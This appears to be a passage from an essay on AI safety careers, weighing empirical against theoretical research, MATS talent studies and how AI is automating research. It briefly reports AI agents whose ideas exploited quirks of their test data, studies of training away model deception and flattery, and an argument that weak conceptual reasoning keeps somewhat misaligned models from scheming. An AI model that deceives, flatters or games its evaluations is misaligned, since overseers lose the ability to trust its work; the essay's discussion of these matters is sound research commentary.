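The other is a test of research taste, in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 47% of applicants in the top grade were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 12% of those in the bottom grade. The test therefore agrees to some extent with mentors' judgement of applicants, but MATS had no ratings of that cohort's work yet. MATS also caught 24 people misusing AI tools, whose average score was about the same as the top grade's, so anyone who tries a test like this at home with an AI's help will learn little about their own taste.

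In medicine, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied graduates of two American programmes that combine a medical degree with a PhD. Nothing they measured about applicants predicted performance in the programme or later research effort, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Like the MATS analysis, the study covered only people who had been admitted, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

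*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, written by someone who has been through the process, is more positive. It describes most safety organisations' interviews as "meritocratic and high signal". But an organisation rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done, so its staff can easily overestimate how well they choose. The same piece advises people to do the kind of work they want to be hired for and show the results, which is good advice whether or not the interviews are accurate. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, but this doesn't help much, because many of them might have done so without the programme.

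There isn't even indirect evidence of this kind for theoretical work, but ARC's own expectations suggest that fit is hard to judge. In 2023 ARC gave candidates a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a phone call and a full day of interviews. It still expected to offer full-time jobs to only about half of the visiting researchers it took on. Some of the others may have had different plans, or ARC may not have had a post for them. But ARC evidently thought it needed to work with someone for one to three months to judge their fit, and a beginner who spends 100 hours alone with the ELK report has much less to go on.

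## Is the division a good guide to choosing a career?

The four roles overlap more than the division suggests. 80,000 Hours itself says that people who lead empirical research need theoretical understanding. Ideas also move from theory to experiment. Debate, for example, began as a theoretical proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Researchers can now test this by giving one model the true answer to defend and another a false one, and seeing whether a judge who knows nothing about the subject picks the true answer.

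80,000 Hours can reply that it describes a spectrum, which can be useful without exact boundaries. Someone who dislikes programming still learns which end to avoid. But a single spectrum from "current systems" to "future systems" leaves out differences in how researchers find out they are wrong, which matter a great deal to the person doing the work.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can check it. In what he calls normal science, an experiment or a formal method such as proof can expose a mistake, while in conceptual research people can only think about the arguments and discuss them. Einstein's work on relativity needed a great conceptual leap, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research on this definition, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

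This puts mathematics closer to experiment than to philosophy, but 80,000 Hours groups it with conceptual work. Some cases are unclear. For example, Carlsmith lists logical induction as conceptual, while Rogers-Smith counts it as mathematical. Someone unsure where they belong on the spectrum could ask how long they would be happy to work without knowing whether they were right.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

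MATS, the mentoring programme, has used a different division, based on what people do for a research team. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It describes three types of people, which correspond only loosely to 80,000 Hours' roles.

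| Type | Main contribution | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| **Connector** | Links theory with experiments and develops new research agendas | Research lead, often somewhere in the middle of the spectrum |
| **Iterator** | Runs experiments quickly and learns from each one | Empirical contributor, or empirical lead with more experience |
| **Amplifier** | Manages people and projects, and communicates | None, though many research leads do some of this |

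Most organisations wanted Iterators. The safety teams at large AI companies had a backlog of experiments to run, and small nonprofits usually already had a founder with a vision. Organisations with roughly 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. In a comment on the study, a co-author described a typical request as 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

Amplifiers are the most useful addition to 80,000 Hours' scheme. The organisation says the field is short of managers, but its scheme combines managing a team with setting the research direction. Several people who were hiring told yams and colleagues that they preferred collaborative skills to research vision, which seemed to go with being less willing to compromise. A person with a reasonable technical background who is good at running projects could therefore be valuable without being a strong candidate for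 any of the four roles. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting Amplifiers was the easiest way to make progress in building the field.

The study is less helpful for theorists. The researchers saw few openings for more theoretical work, so they concentrated on research with a strong basis in experiment. A mathematician who mainly proves theorems has no obvious place in it. Its method also favours Iterators. One reader commented that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Connectors often start new organisations, which a survey of existing ones leaves out.

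A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important hire, and that research engineers mattered more than the study suggested. A co-author replied that research engineers are a kind of Iterator, and that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. An organisation can therefore want many more Iterators than managers, yet need its next manager more urgently than its next Iterator.

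Nobody seems to have tested whether these types predict success better than 80,000 Hours' roles do. yams and colleagues thought Iterators were easy to recognise, and that of two people with the same score on the CodeSignal programming test, the faster one was the stronger Iterator. MATS's 2026 analysis gives some reason to doubt this, since CodeSignal scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings among the people MATS admitted. The most widely trusted way to identify Connectors was through conversations with several experts over weeks, which a beginner can't easily arrange.

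MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Organisations still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. In a comment, the report's author said that AI companies were starting to look for a mixture of the two types, or for Iterators with "extreme research taste". The author also thought the 2024 types had held up fairly well, but hadn't formally checked. The predictions about Connectors came from people who were hiring Iterators at the time, and the 2024 interviewees had disagreed about future needs.

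### Whether both kinds of work are equally valuable

80,000 Hours' advice to choose mainly by fit works only if the difference in a person's fit for empirical and theoretical work is larger than the difference in value between the two. Suppose an hour of good empirical work reduces risk twice as much as an hour of equally good theoretical work. A person would then have to be more than twice as good at theory for theory to be the better choice. Some people are that much better at theory, but many have similar ability in both.

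Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, thought in 2022 that empirical and theoretical work differed greatly in value. She expected "the vast majority of technical work needed to reduce AI takeover risk" to be empirical, measured by either hours of work or credit for the result. She was sceptical of most of the theoretical alignment research she had seen. Her main exception was ARC's research, and she disclosed that ARC's founder was her husband.

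Critics replied that theorists had discovered the alignment problem, and that experiments had so far mostly made AI more capable. Cotra answered that she was talking about future work. She compared the early theorists to a company's founders, who deserve a great deal of credit but tend to own only about a tenth of the company once it is large. She also thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it didn't share her view of the problem and so worked on less central difficulties. So even someone who accepts her main claim has a reason to study the conceptual arguments before choosing experiments.

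The case for theory is that its results may hold for systems very different from today's. The impossibility theorem about ELK, for instance, covers any AI system that meets its assumptions, however capable. Experimenters have to hope that what they find in current models will hold for later ones, which is why Irving is recruiting theorists. But theorists also have to predict which assumptions future systems will meet. A theorem makes its assumptions explicit, which helps people argue about them.

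Carlsmith's position is compatible with both views. He assumes that building superintelligence safely will require much more conceptual research. But first he wants to build an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that this mostly requires more of the empirical work that people are already doing. Such an AI could then help with the conceptual problems. If he is right, Cotra's claim is a good guide to what most people should do in the next few years. It would be a poor guide if the AI couldn't be trusted with conceptual work, because too few people in the field would be able to notice.

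Her claim is also mostly about the total amount of work needed, while a person choosing a career needs to know where one more researcher would help most. Many more people do empirical work than theory, so an additional theorist could be worth more than an additional experimenter, even if experiments eventually deserve most of the credit. How much more depends on whether empirical research is getting crowded. One of the MATS study's authors thought in 2024 that each of the research agendas at the organisations they interviewed could probably absorb over 100 more Iterators if it had the managers and the money. That suggests more empirical researchers would still have been useful then, though it is weak evidence about what happens when AI can run many of the experiments.

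Someone about equally suited to both kinds of work should probably choose empirical research, which also has more jobs. Someone who is much better at theory shouldn't be put off by Cotra's view.

### Which skills AI is replacing

Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its share of the research appears to be smaller. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but the increase is very large.

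Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives a reason to expect AI to take over some kinds of research sooner than others. People have to be able to tell good research from bad to train an AI to do it and to decide whether to use the results. This is easiest when there is a number to improve, such as how often a model deceives its users. It is harder in normal science, but experiments and proofs have helped scientists reach agreement for centuries. In philosophy and forecasting, experts can disagree indefinitely. Carlsmith therefore expects empirical alignment research to be easier to automate safely than conceptual research, and wants to use automated empirical research to find better ways of checking conceptual work.

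Carlsmith isn't certain that AI will automate empirical research before conceptual research. He thinks AI systems are already decent at philosophy, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, objects that normal science depends heavily on conceptual progress. If so, companies that want AI scientists have a commercial reason to improve AI's conceptual thinking too. However, the people checking those scientists' results would still have the help of experiments, which Carlsmith's conceptual researchers lack.

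The evidence from 2026 mostly fits his argument. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments for a given research problem. The eight open-ended tasks included selecting training data and protecting a model against malicious prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, a separate AI agent coded and ran it, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The 24 human experts worked in the same way, with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip, but without AI help in designing experiments.

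Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. However, the tasks had quick, reliable scores, and the problems were fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure the ability to choose a good problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

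In two studies, researchers had AI agents do alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested them on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which resembles the problem of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

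When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, it made no clear difference. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't adapt the idea well enough, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents had worked with. This is a small example of theorists' worry that results from experiments on current models may not carry over to future ones, though both models here were current.

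*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better transfer. Its agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans couldn't. More tellingly, starting the agents from a human's idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people already know how to measure, and contrast them with problems like ELK, where a fallible human has to judge the answer.

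AI does much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark also treats the researchers' opinions as correct, so a model with better judgment than theirs would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

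In practice, companies also seem to have kept this part of the job for people. According to *rTaste* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

Models are getting closer to experts at judging conceptual arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of how well a model rates philosophical arguments, how consistent its beliefs are and how well it handles problems in decision theory. The best model scored 73.6 in August, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024. Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. The index doesn't yet measure how well models come up with arguments, but anyone planning a career around being better than AI at conceptual reasoning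 should still expect that lead to shrink.

It may shrink faster if developers work on it deliberately, as Cooper and colleagues hope they will. williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that they shouldn't, because weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of why today's somewhat misaligned models don't scheme.

In mathematics, AI is now solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. One is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polyhedra, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. Hirsch originally asked whether any two corners are always connected by a path of at most *n* − *d* edges, where *n* is the number of faces and *d* the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. Mathematicians then asked whether the number of edges needed is at least always below some polynomial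 in *n* and *d*, and disagreed about the likely answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI showed that no such polynomial exists. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released a solution to the other big open problem in optimisation in the same week. Kalai (2026) reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

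### What this means for each kind of researcher

For engineers, writing code is becoming less valuable than knowing what to ask for and noticing when the result is bad. The organisations MATS interviewed in 2025 said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted poor code without question. They expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. An experienced engineer can still reasonably follow 80,000 Hours' advice to apply now, and Shah's team wants people who can get safety measures into a product. But MATS found that large AI companies tend to fill such jobs from their existing engineers, so this may not be an easy way in for outsiders.

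Beginners have a harder problem, because contributors have traditionally learned research taste by running other people's experiments for several years. If AI agents run most of those experiments, newcomers will have to start choosing their own much earlier, and the distinction between contributors and leads will be less useful for planning a career.

Mathematicians can no longer count on being needed to prove things. Theorems are among the easiest research results to check, so proving them is one of the first skills AI will probably take over. But the Hirsch conjecture was already a precise question, and alignment has few of those, so mathematicians who enjoy finding the right definition are in a better position than those who mainly enjoy finding the proof. Their work will look more like conceptual research, with AI doing more of the mathematics.

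Conceptual researchers have skills that AI has been slower to match, but this doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Organisations told MATS that they expected to value Connectors more, but they may not have vacancies for them. Conceptual researchers can become easier to employ by using AI to turn their ideas into experiments or formal claims, which now takes less programming or mathematics than it used to.

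80,000 Hours' paper-replication test needs changing for the same reason. In TasteVal, an AI agent implemented every experiment from a description, so a person's ability to do this by hand is now weaker evidence of how useful they would be.

A person could instead borrow *rTaste*'s procedure for testing AI agents. They would read a new paper, propose five small follow-up experiments, predict each result in writing, and rank the experiments by how worthwhile they seem. A coding agent would then run all five, including the lowest-ranked. Surprising results would show where the person had misunderstood the paper, and comparing the ranking with what they learned from each experiment would give them some feedback on their taste. Five experiments are too few to judge anyone by, but a person could probably repeat the exercise with several papers in the few hundred hours that DeepMind allowed for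 one paper.
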